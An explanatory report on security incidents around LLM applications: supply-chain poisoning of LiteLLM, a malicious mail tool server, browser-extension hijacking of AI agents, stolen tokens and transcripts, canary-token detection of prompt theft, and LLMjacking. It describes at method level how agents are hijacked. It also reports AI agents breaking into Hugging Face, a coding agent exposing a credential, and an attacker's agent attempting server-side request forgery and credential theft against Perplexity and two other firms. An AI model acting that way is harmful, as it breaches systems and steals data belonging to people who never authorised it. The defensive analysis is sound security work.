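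That total soon went out of date. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that CISA added seven more exploited flaws in early September, including ones in LiteLLM, Starlette and Kestra. LiteLLM's third entry brings the total to at least eleven. Starlette is a general framework for web services, and Kestra is a general tool for automating workflows. Counting both as part of the LLM stack would bring the total to thirteen.

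KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the whole catalogue from January to 27 November. ThreatCluster's *CISA KEV Catalog Grows by 20% in 2025, Reaching 1,484 Vulnerabilities* gives the total at the end of 2025, so the catalogue should now hold about 1,808 entries if CISA removed none. Eleven to thirteen entries would still be less than 1% of that. The count could be higher, because CISA added roughly a hundred flaws of all kinds after the early September batch.

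A share of the whole catalogue understates the current problem, because many entries are older than the LLM software. At least six of the ten entries Vectra AI lists were added in 2026, which is at least 3% of the 191 entries added that year up to the day of the count. For comparison, KBY Technologies attributes 12.7% of the 2026 additions to Microsoft.

The catalogue lists flaws without counting victims, so an entry may stand for one break-in or for thousands. It also has gaps. The 27 August edition omitted the profile-picture flaw in Langflow, although CrowdSec had been seeing attempts to exploit it for a week, and it omitted Ray's disputed weakness too. The six entries for Langflow are better evidence about that product than about LLM software in general. The catalogue is most useful when a company checks it against a list of the software it runs, including software that a team installed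 only to try out, such as a copy of Langflow in marketing.

### The poisoned LiteLLM releases

All the attacks above need a flaw in the victim's software. In March 2026, attackers instead put malicious code into LiteLLM, and the victims installed it.

According to Datadog Security Labs, a group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy first, then the security company Checkmarx, and then LiteLLM. Trivy is a program that developers use to scan their software for known flaws, and LiteLLM's developers ran it automatically whenever they built a new release. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* shows that their script always fetched the latest version of Trivy, so it fetched the malicious one.

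*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and technical head, explains how one bad scanner let attackers publish releases of LiteLLM. Every step of the build ran in the same environment, and its settings contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner didn't need those credentials but could read them. The attackers then used them to upload two releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which programmers install Python software. They didn't change the source code on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

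The code in both releases searched the machine for secrets and collected cloud credentials, database passwords, settings files, command histories, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted them and sent them to a server whose address, for version 1.82.8, looked like LiteLLM's own. On machines that belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers managed as one, version 1.82.8 also tried to read the whole cluster's secrets and install a back door on every computer in it, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

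In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only if a program loaded the gateway part of the package. In 1.82.8, it ran every time Python started, including during installation, so an automated build that installed this version could lose its secrets even if it never used LiteLLM.

FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM to reach models from several makers, was the first to report the attack to PyPI. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits FutureSearch researcher Callum McMahon. An MCP plug-in for the code editor Cursor depended on LiteLLM and brought in the new release without anyone at FutureSearch choosing to install it. A bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed, and an engineer went looking for the cause. Without that bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much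 longer.

Published accounts disagree about how long the releases were available and how many people downloaded them.

| Account | Time online on 24 March | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not stated |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| NHS Digital | 2 hours 59 minutes | Not stated |

The figures in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) deserve the most trust, because PyPI runs the store and blocked the releases. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. That rules out the 40 minutes given in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which would mean PyPI blocked the releases before it received any report. The commonly repeated figure of three hours fits the times in NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), which puts the block at 13:38, somewhat later than PyPI's timing allows.

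FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 47,000 downloads in PyPI's logs, but assumed a 46-minute window. That is about 1,000 downloads a minute, and PyPI's numbers give about 800. The two counts are therefore compatible, and 47,000 is too low mainly because that window ends too early.

Neither number is a count of victims, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the gateway. But one stolen cloud key can expose a whole company.

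### What would have stopped it?

Systems were exposed if they installed new LiteLLM releases automatically. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time took the latest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted a poisoned release. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image specifies exact versions. Better resistance to planted instructions would not have helped, because the malicious code did not pass through a model.

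PyPI recommends that developers use a lock file and a waiting period. A lock file lists the exact version of every package and a digital fingerprint of its contents, and installation fails if either has changed. With a waiting period of three days, the installer ignores any release younger than that. This would have blocked the poisoned releases of LiteLLM and of the telephone package Telnyx. The same campaign put the Telnyx releases online three days after LiteLLM's, and they stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes.

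Waiting to install updates can also leave users exposed, as happened with LiteLLM. After the attack, the company advised users to stay on a safe version such as 1.82.6. That version was free of the malware but contained the tool-server preview flaw, which LiteLLM fixed only in 1.83.7 and which attackers were using by June. Companies that followed the advice and didn't update later remained vulnerable to that flaw. PyPI therefore wants waiting periods to be combined with vulnerability scanning, so that users can install security fixes without waiting.

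FutureSearch says that PyPI's "Trusted Publishers" system would have prevented the attack. With it, PyPI accepts uploads only from a registered build process, which receives a credential that expires too quickly for a thief to use later. "Prevented" is probably too strong, because the malicious scanner was already running inside LiteLLM's build process and could perhaps have misused a short-lived credential immediately. Dholakia and Jaff plan to adopt short-lived credentials and also to run security scans in a separate environment from publishing, a change that seems at least as important.

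The wholesaler's accounting connector installs each new release automatically, the same weakness that spread the LiteLLM malware. Keeping the connector on a fixed version, and updating it only after waiting a few days and reviewing the changes, would take a clerk or administrator perhaps an hour a month.

### Malicious tool servers

Instead of taking over a real project, as in the LiteLLM case, attackers can publish their own tool server and wait for people to connect it. The first well-documented case was postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI. It let an agent send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service that had no involvement in the package.

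The package's first fifteen versions worked as advertised. In September 2025 its publisher released version 1.0.16, which added one line that blind-copied every message to an outside address. The agent still sent each email with a normal tool call and the recipient still received it, but the publisher also got a copy. These copies would have included password resets, invoices and internal notes.

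Koi Security, the vendor that found the extra line, counted about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations used the package, based on an assumption about how many downloads lead to real use. Postmark confirmed that the package was a fake and told users to remove it. The publisher deleted it from npm, but at companies that had already installed it, the copying continued until someone removed the package.

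An agent had little chance of detecting the copying, because the model receives only a tool's description and its result, and both were correct. The tool server's code did the copying after the model had made its request, so a record of the agent's tool calls would also look normal. The mail service's record of recipients would show the extra address.

Narrower permissions would have helped here if the mail service had enforced them. The wholesaler's mail system could let the assistant write only to registered suppliers, and it would then reject a blind copy to anyone else, whichever program added it. A limit in the tool server's code would not help, because the attacker writes that code.

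A company can reduce the risk by getting connectors from the maker of the service they connect to, and by checking the package name on that maker's website. These steps would have exposed postmark-mcp at once, but they would not have caught the LiteLLM releases, which came from the project's genuine account.

### Browser extensions

Attackers can also get in through AI assistants in browsers. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes research by the company Forever Security on Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and the Claude extension for Chrome. In each product, the component that acts inside the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page. A browser extension with two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use, could alter that page and send its own commands. It could then control the agent in four of the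 five products, and in Chrome it could read files and turn on the camera.

These attacks were demonstrations, and they require the victim to install the hostile extension first. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The findings for the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account. An extension that is safe enough for a company to allow in an ordinary browser may be too powerful in a browser with an agent.

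### Model files that run code

A model file is mostly numbers, but some formats can also hold code. Python's "pickle" format, which many developers have used to share models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. An instruction can call any function that the file names, including one that starts another program. An attacker can add such a call to a working model and upload the result to a public site. When someone loads the file, the call runs with that person's permissions, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

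Companies and model-sharing sites scan these files for suspicious calls, but researchers and attackers have repeatedly got malicious files past the scanners. *ShadowPickle*, a July 2026 preprint, reports that its most successful attack evaded scanners 63% of the time, according to Vectra AI, which cautions that nobody has replicated the result. Discoveries of real malicious files have been smaller than the headlines suggested, and one much-discussed case in February 2025 consisted of two models.

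The safer format is safetensors. A safetensors file contains the model's numbers and a short header that gives the name, type and shape of each block of numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. Some models still need extra Python code from the same download, and a user who agrees to run that code is trusting its author completely. Safetensors also can't help if someone trained the model to misbehave, because the bad behaviour is then in the numbers. When a model exists only as a pickle file, the owner can load it in a sandbox with no credentials or network connection and convert it to safetensors there.

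Datasets can be dangerous in the same way, and a company that screens only model files will not check them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents began with a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's disclosure, which Vectra AI quotes, the dataset got the company's processing software to run code on one machine. From there the intruders took control of the underlying computer, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

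## What can attackers do with stolen keys, tokens and transcripts?

Several of the break-ins above ended with intruders copying credentials, which an application needs because nobody is there to type a password. The wholesaler's invoice assistant has three access tokens and an API key.

Most access tokens follow a standard called OAuth. An administrator logs in to the mail system once, passes any second check, such as a code on a phone, and approves a list of rights for the application. The mail system then issues an access token, and often a refresh token, which the application can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The mail system usually accepts any request that carries a valid token, whoever sends it, so a thief with a copy doesn't have to log in or pass the second check.

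Many applications keep these secrets in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion into a company's LiteLLM gateway in which the attacker's code read the environment variables of a single process and picked out the keys for model providers, the gateway's own master key, database connection details and passwords.

If someone stole the wholesaler's credentials, the damage would depend on which ones they got.

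| Stolen credential | What the thief could do | What would stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox token | Read every message and send mail from the company's address | Contracts that nobody has mailed |
| Contract token | Copy every supplier's prices and bank details | Changing a contract |
| Accounting token | Create payment drafts and change the account number in existing ones | Releasing a payment, which takes a clerk |
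| Model API key | Run models at the wholesaler's expense and, at some providers, read files stored under the account | The other three systems |

None of this requires prompt injection.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and pass likely buyers to the sales staff. It connects to the companies' systems, most often sales and support records in Salesforce. Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored the tokens for those connections in its cloud environment, so one break-in there could give an attacker access to the records of hundreds of companies.

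Salesloft, drawing on an investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant, says an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took customers' OAuth tokens. Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

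Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported on 26 August 2025 that the thefts from customers' Salesforce systems took place between 8 August and at least 18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of data, including support cases and user records, and searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. Google concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. Support records are a good place to find them because customers paste keys into their tickets when they ask for help.

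A Google analyst told reporters that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, a count of exposed companies rather than confirmed losses. Google's first assessment covered only Salesforce, but on 28 August it reported that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as stolen.

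Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, published one of the most detailed accounts by a victim. The attackers entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days learning how it was organised. On 17 August they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the job to hide the export. Cloudflare later searched the same text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

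Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security problem in Drift, and it and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens that day. The known thefts had started twelve days earlier, and the intruder had first entered GitHub about five months earlier. Salesloft and Salesforce notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the export. Cloudflare's Salesforce system had received requests with a valid token from an application that Cloudflare had approved.

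The same attack failed at Okta, which sells login systems. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's connections only from approved internet addresses, so the stolen token did not work from the attackers' machines. Most companies can set such a rule without the supplier's help if the supplier connects from fixed addresses and the receiving system supports the restriction.

### Notion's transcripts at Fireworks AI

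Stolen conversations with a model, like stolen support tickets, are useful to thieves because of what people typed into them. Fireworks AI runs openly available models for tens of thousands of customers. One was Notion, a service for notes and shared documents. Notion used Fireworks to generate some of its assistant's answers and to categorize users' questions for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI.

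UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports the timeline in Notion's announcement. Fireworks told its customers about an intrusion on the evening of 2 November 2026, and at first the developers believed it had affected only synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection the next morning anyway and deleted its files at Fireworks. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked. The companies had a confirmed list of the stolen data on 8 November, and Notion began notifying customers the next day.

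If Notion had waited for that list, it would have sent new conversations to a compromised provider for another five days. Deleting the files was also sensible, but it could not remove copies the attackers had already made.

The attackers obtained transcripts connected with Insights, which affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the records contained what users had typed and the model's answers, but no author names, workspace identifiers or tool results. Tool results would have included documents that the assistant had fetched. Even without them, an answer that quoted such a document could have revealed part of it. Notion said that users' saved notes were safe.

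Removing a name from a transcript protects its author only if the text doesn't identify them. It doesn't protect a password or API key in the text, because a service accepts a valid key from anyone who has it. Deleting the conversation doesn't help either, because the key works until its issuer revokes it. Notion therefore told affected users to replace such secrets with the services that issued them.

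Fireworks said that someone had misused internal credentials to access environment variables for a limited number of customer accounts. According to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the attacker entered through Fireworks' cloud provider and reached its development system. The attacker also took payment information and some datasets. Fireworks suspected that the attacker wanted to resell access to models. The company had an earlier data leak in October.

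The invoice assistant's requests include the results of its contract searches, so the wholesaler's provider handles more sensitive text than the Notion records contained. An intruder who copied those requests would get prices and bank details without accessing the contract store.

### The Dragos experiment

Neither Notion nor its users could have seen the theft at Fireworks from their own systems. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, looked for a way to detect such thefts from outside. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a canary token, a planted secret such as a unique web address or fake credentials that nobody had a legitimate reason to use.

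Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. If someone later opened the address or tried the credentials, he knew which request had contained them.

On 19 November, Dragos published evidence of break-ins at three or more inference providers, the earliest starting in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that none of the three knew about the break-ins until the researchers told them.

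The largest theft involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker copied every request from those periods, including some that the provider rejected before a model ran. The copying must therefore have happened near where requests arrive, before they reach the machines that run the models. A promise to delete prompts after processing does not protect against copying at that stage.

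The thief tried some of the planted keys within hours, using them to list stored files, search AWS's stores for passwords, try to switch on access to models and try to add new users to stay in the account. AWS received tens of thousands of requests made with the planted keys. One attacker appears to have broken into two of the providers, because secrets from both turned up on the same rented server.

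Other leaks needed no break-in. On a marketplace where anyone can sell access to models, some sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on request logging and read the logged requests. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. A planted key reached that person through a routing service that had been sending some of its customers' traffic to the marketplace without telling them. The routing service has since told Dragos that it has stopped doing this.

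Moore also found that systems at a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the secret addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. When a request carried a setting that ruled out collecting or keeping the data, the lab's systems still opened the address about two times in three. The same visits followed when prompts reached the lab's models by way of some American hosting companies. In one case, somebody posted a secret address in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it.

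### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to a pool of inference providers. It defines Zero Data Retention as not routinely storing prompts or responses after processing, with an exception for child sexual abuse material. OpenRouter relies on each provider to keep that promise. As Moore put it in Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

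After the experiment, OpenRouter removed three providers and stopped offering Zero Data Retention on 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. It acted on some of these only as a precaution. It also notified customers who might have been affected, said that nobody had breached its own systems, and adopted Dragos's method as a permanent test of its providers.

Published accounts differ on which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*, a Colombian article that cites OpenRouter's statement and the news site BleepingComputer, names Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the three, and that the report did not link those companies' own disclosures to the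 removals.

According to ENTER.CO, the three companies described quite different failures. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download samples of prompts stored in June and July. Phala said an attacker had compromised a server on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Novita said a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November. Because Novita did not describe a break-in, the three companies in the article may not be the three that Dragos found compromised.

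### What planted secrets can show about the industry

Use of a planted AWS key is very strong evidence that the user or an accomplice read the prompt containing it. Dragos concluded that the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. This is reasonable because Dragos sent its test prompts through the same systems as ordinary traffic, although the experiment could not observe that copying directly.

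A visit to a planted web address is weaker evidence, because an automatic safety check or a search feature might open links in a prompt without anyone intending theft. A visit still shows that the text reached a system which acted on it, and a visit weeks later suggests that someone had kept the text or the link. Moore worked out where on a route each leak had happened by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers.

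Unused planted keys prove much less than a used one. Suppose a researcher sends 10,000 planted keys to a provider and nobody uses any of them. If thieves read a share *r* of the requests and try a share *u* of the keys they read, the chance of no alarm is (1 − *ru*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to about 5% when *ru* is 0.03%, so a larger value is unlikely. But thieves who wanted source code and ignored the keys could still have read every request. The formula also assumes that thieves are equally active throughout the test, and a researcher would miss a short break-in on days when they sent no keys.

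The three providers are therefore a minimum for the services Moore tested. They can't be turned into an industry rate, because he did not sample providers at random or weight them by how many companies use them. Techno-Science (2026) also notes that the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Many of the striking findings come from resellers and cheap routes. A company that buys directly from a large provider avoids those intermediaries, though it would still be wise to keep passwords out of its prompts.

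### LLMjacking

A stolen model key is worth money even if its owner has no data worth stealing, because thieves can run models at the victim's expense or sell access to others. Using stolen credentials this way is called LLMjacking, a practice Sysdig described in May 2024.

Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* explains how the resale works. The thieves run scripts to find out which models each stolen credential can access, then load the working credentials into a reverse proxy, a server that forwards each customer's prompt to the model with one of the stolen keys and returns the answer. The provider bills the key's owner. One proxy that Sysdig found had 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone. Spreading requests over many keys keeps each victim's bill low enough that they may not notice.

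In 2024, the security vendor Permiso left an AWS key on GitHub to see what attackers would do with it. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that attackers picked it up within minutes and eventually used it to power a sexual role-play chat service. In two days, the chat service sent more than 75,000 successful requests to models on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several makers. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse, so the owner of a stolen key may face problems beyond the bill.

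SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that the heavy use started about 40 days after the leak. AWS had warned Permiso about the exposed key on the first day, so a real owner who acted on that warning would have had more than a month to revoke the key before the heavy use began. AWS objected that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice, as most experiments with bait do.

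By 2026 some of these thieves had begun to divide up the work. Techzine describes a campaign, discovered by the vendor Pillar Security, in which one group searched the internet for exposed AI services, a second checked whether they worked, and a marketplace resold access to models from more than 30 providers. Pillar's bait systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Only Pillar has published figures for this campaign, and they don't measure the number of victims.

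Resellers compete with people who get cheap access in other ways. In August 2026, Okta's researchers found a service called Poison Claude that charged 5 to 15% of the official price. It said it pooled accounts that had received free AWS credits. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that a configuration error revealed 881 users.

If a thief has to match those prices, a 10,000-dollar bill on a stolen key would bring in only 500 to 1,500 dollars, so the victim would lose roughly 7 to 20 times what the thief earns. The business can still be profitable because the thief doesn't pay for computing power. The main costs are finding keys, replacing revoked ones, and running the proxy. Shortening the time a stolen key works reduces what the thief can earn from it, and a spending limit caps that amount.

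The customers take a risk too. Okta notes that the operator of such a proxy can see every prompt that passes through it. An employee who uses a cut-price service for work may hand company data to a criminal even if no one attacks the company.

### Where thieves find the keys

Developers publish many keys by accident. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission before it runs most commands, and users can tell it not to ask again. It then saved the approved command in a settings file, including any password the command contained. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security firm Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file in public GitHub repositories in 2026. Of these, 1,122 (about 1%) contained at least one real secret.

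Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. Two widely used secret scanners flagged 564 and 643 of the 1,122 files, and 215 got past both. Anthropic's head of Claude Code said that the program adds the file to a list of files to keep out of the repository, so users must have added these copies themselves.

Thieves also request configuration files that administrators have left exposed on web servers. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (ai.rud.is, September 2026) described a visitor who did this while posing as a web crawler called GrokBot. The researchers had put out fake configuration files containing cloud credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them.

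### The attempt on Perplexity

On 2 December 2026, the AI search company Perplexity reported that an attacker had spent about two weeks trying to steal credentials for its models on Amazon Bedrock, using an AI agent for most of the work. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) quotes Perplexity's account at length.

The attacker opened disposable accounts starting on 24 October and at first sent few requests. On 2 November the agent switched to fast sweeps, sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of roughly 60 a second. Punto Informatico's *Perplexity rileva e blocca furto di token con tool AI* reports a peak of 200 a second. When Perplexity's usage limits stopped one account, the attacker moved to another, using more than 40 email addresses and about 290 proxy addresses in all.

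In one line of attack, the agent tried to exploit the way Perplexity fetches web pages for its users. Machines in a cloud can request temporary credentials from an internal address that outsiders cannot reach. The agent submitted links meant to make Perplexity's servers visit this address and return the credentials, a technique called server-side request forgery. The servers checked where each link led and refused. The agent also guessed more than 3,300 names of files that might hold secrets in Perplexity's cloud storage, but opened none of the private ones.

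Perplexity learned how the operation worked because the attacker had left more than 10,000 files publicly accessible on a server. The files showed that the agent ran on Cairn, an open-source security-testing program. A person sets the goal, and Cairn records what its agents learn and gives them new tasks. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours. Failed attempts that would discourage a human attacker did little to deter the agents, which labelled 37 lines of attack as dead ends and then used 19 of them as starting points for something new.

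The files also showed break-ins at two other companies. At the first, the agent found a customer's OAuth token that had been deleted from the code but remained in the repository's history. The token still worked, and the agent used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace and obtain temporary AWS credentials, which did not include permission to use Bedrock. At the second, the agent got in through an exposed management interface on a demonstration system. It collected stored passwords and cloud credentials over 15 hours, but AWS refused its attempts to reach the models.

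NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that Perplexity warned both companies on 4 November, while the intrusions were under way, and that the attacker wanted access to two particular models in all three cases. At the first company, narrow permissions kept the agent from reaching those models but did not protect the customer's workspace.

The claim that nothing leaked at Perplexity is based on the company's own investigation. Perplexity's account of the other two companies comes largely from the agents' notes, and it warns that agents can misread a response or exaggerate their access. The files do not show whether the attacker planned to resell access to the models, as in other LLMjacking, or to use them for further attacks.

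## How fast are LLM-based applications being deployed?

Attacks can become more common simply because there is more to attack, so defenders need to know how fast the number of targets is growing. Surveys use "adoption" to mean four different things: firms that use AI, people who use it, applications in operation, and the data and tools those applications can access. Only the last two measure what an attacker can take over.

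A count of firms that use AI does not measure how many LLM-based applications attackers can target. The wholesaler entered that count when a clerk first asked a chatbot to improve a letter, although an attacker then had no mailbox token to steal and no tool call to redirect. Connecting the invoice assistant to the mailbox, the contracts and the accounting system created a target, but the wholesaler still counted as one firm, and it would still count as one if it added five more assistants.

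Counts of people who use AI have the same limitation. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that about 41% of individuals in a US survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot puts that text at risk, as the theft at Fireworks AI showed, but doesn't give an attacker any tools to control.

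### American firms

The longest official data series on business use of AI comes from a survey that the US Census Bureau sends to firms every two weeks. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, which is growth by a factor of about 1.6 per year. Allen calculates a similar rate of 68% for the year to September 2025.

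The bureau then broadened the question to cover AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The wholesaler uses its assistant for invoices, not for the pallets it sells, so it might have answered no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one.

About 18% of firms said yes to the new question in November 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a range of 17% to 20% between mid-December and early May. The share was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, and 22% in July, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The share therefore rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, and at that rate it would multiply by about 1.35 in a year. Both percentages are rounded to whole numbers, which alone means the yearly factor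 could be anywhere from about 1.25 to 1.46.

The two series cannot be treated as one, and Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, plots them with a visible break and warns against reading the jump as growth. Multiplying the growth within each series, 2.7 times on the old question and 1.22 times on the new one, gives 3.3 times in a little under three years, or about 1.5 times a year. This assumes AI spread through offices at the same pace as through production, but it is a better estimate than calculating growth directly from 3.7% to 22%, which gives about 1.9 times a year, faster than either series grew.

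The old wording seems to have missed the most AI use at large employers. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in November 2025 that the share of firms using AI, weighted by each firm's number of employees, had slipped to 11%. Use had fallen sharply at businesses with more than 250 employees, and the article called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Yet a Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found an employment-weighted share of 32% on the new question between November 2025 and January 2026. AI use cannot have nearly tripled in a few weeks, so many large companies were probably using AI in their offices but not in what they sold.

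According to the working paper's figures, the 18% of firms that use AI employ 32% of workers, so they have, on average, just over twice as many employees as firms that don't use it. An attacker looking for valuable data would probably prefer to target these larger firms.

American firms have become good at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, and it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and the actual share was very close. Between December and May, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. If this prediction was as accurate, the share would have reached about 23% by November 2026, which would be steady growth.

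### Europe and the surveys of executives

The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports Eurostat figures showing that 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives more precise figures of 13.5% in 2024 and 19.95% in 2025, so the share grew by a factor of about 1.5 in a year. The average from 2021 to 2025 was under 1.3 a year, so AI adoption by European firms has sped up.

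The share of enterprises using AI ranges from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. In Bulgaria, it rose from 3.62% in 2023 to 6.47% in 2024 and 8.55% in 2025, according to BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI*. It grew by a factor of 1.8 in the first year and 1.3 in the second.

Eurostat's definition of AI covers more than language models. In 2025, 11.8% of EU enterprises used AI to analyse written language, the most common use. The share with an LLM-based application connected to company data could be much lower than Eurostat's overall figure for AI use.

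Surveys of executives produce far higher numbers. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published one covering about 6,000 firms in four countries. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, reports that 78% of firms in the United States used AI, compared with 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, when the Census Bureau's figure was about 18%. Across the four countries, an average of 41% of firms used LLMs to generate text.

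Much of the gap probably comes from who was surveyed and what they were asked. The Census Bureau surveys employers of every size, most of them small, about the previous two weeks. The NBER team asked chief executives and finance chiefs whether their firms used any of several AI technologies, and found more use at larger firms.

The choice of sample can also raise the reported adoption rate. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had all taken part in the bank's training programme. Of these, 86% used AI in August 2026, up from 77% a year earlier, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. According to the report, the results describe the surveyed businesses and not small firms in general.

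Growth rates from these high starting points look slow even when many of the remaining firms adopt AI. Klement's *High hopes* reports that the British share in the NBER survey was 61% in early 2025, so in rising to 71% it grew by a factor of about 1.2 a year. About a quarter of the firms without AI started using it during that rise, which took less than a year. In the Census series, the rise from 18% to 22% represents about a twentieth of the firms that were not yet using AI.

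### Agents at large companies

McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, asks specifically about agents in its survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% the year before. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

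The survey counts an AI system as an agent if it can take real-world actions and can plan and carry out several steps of a job by itself. The invoice assistant is an agent in nearly the same sense. "Scaling" means the stage beyond experiments and pilots. McKinsey asked this question only of respondents whose organisations regularly used AI, then recalculated the shares for the full sample.

According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the 2026 survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations. McKinsey weighted the responses by each nation's share of world output. The 40% figure for large organisations comes from 595 responses. Even in a random sample of that size, chance could move the figure by about four points in either direction.

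The previous survey ran from 25 June to 29 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, so the two surveys were about ten months apart. The increase from 27% to 40% over that time is a factor of about 1.5, or nearly 1.6 a year.

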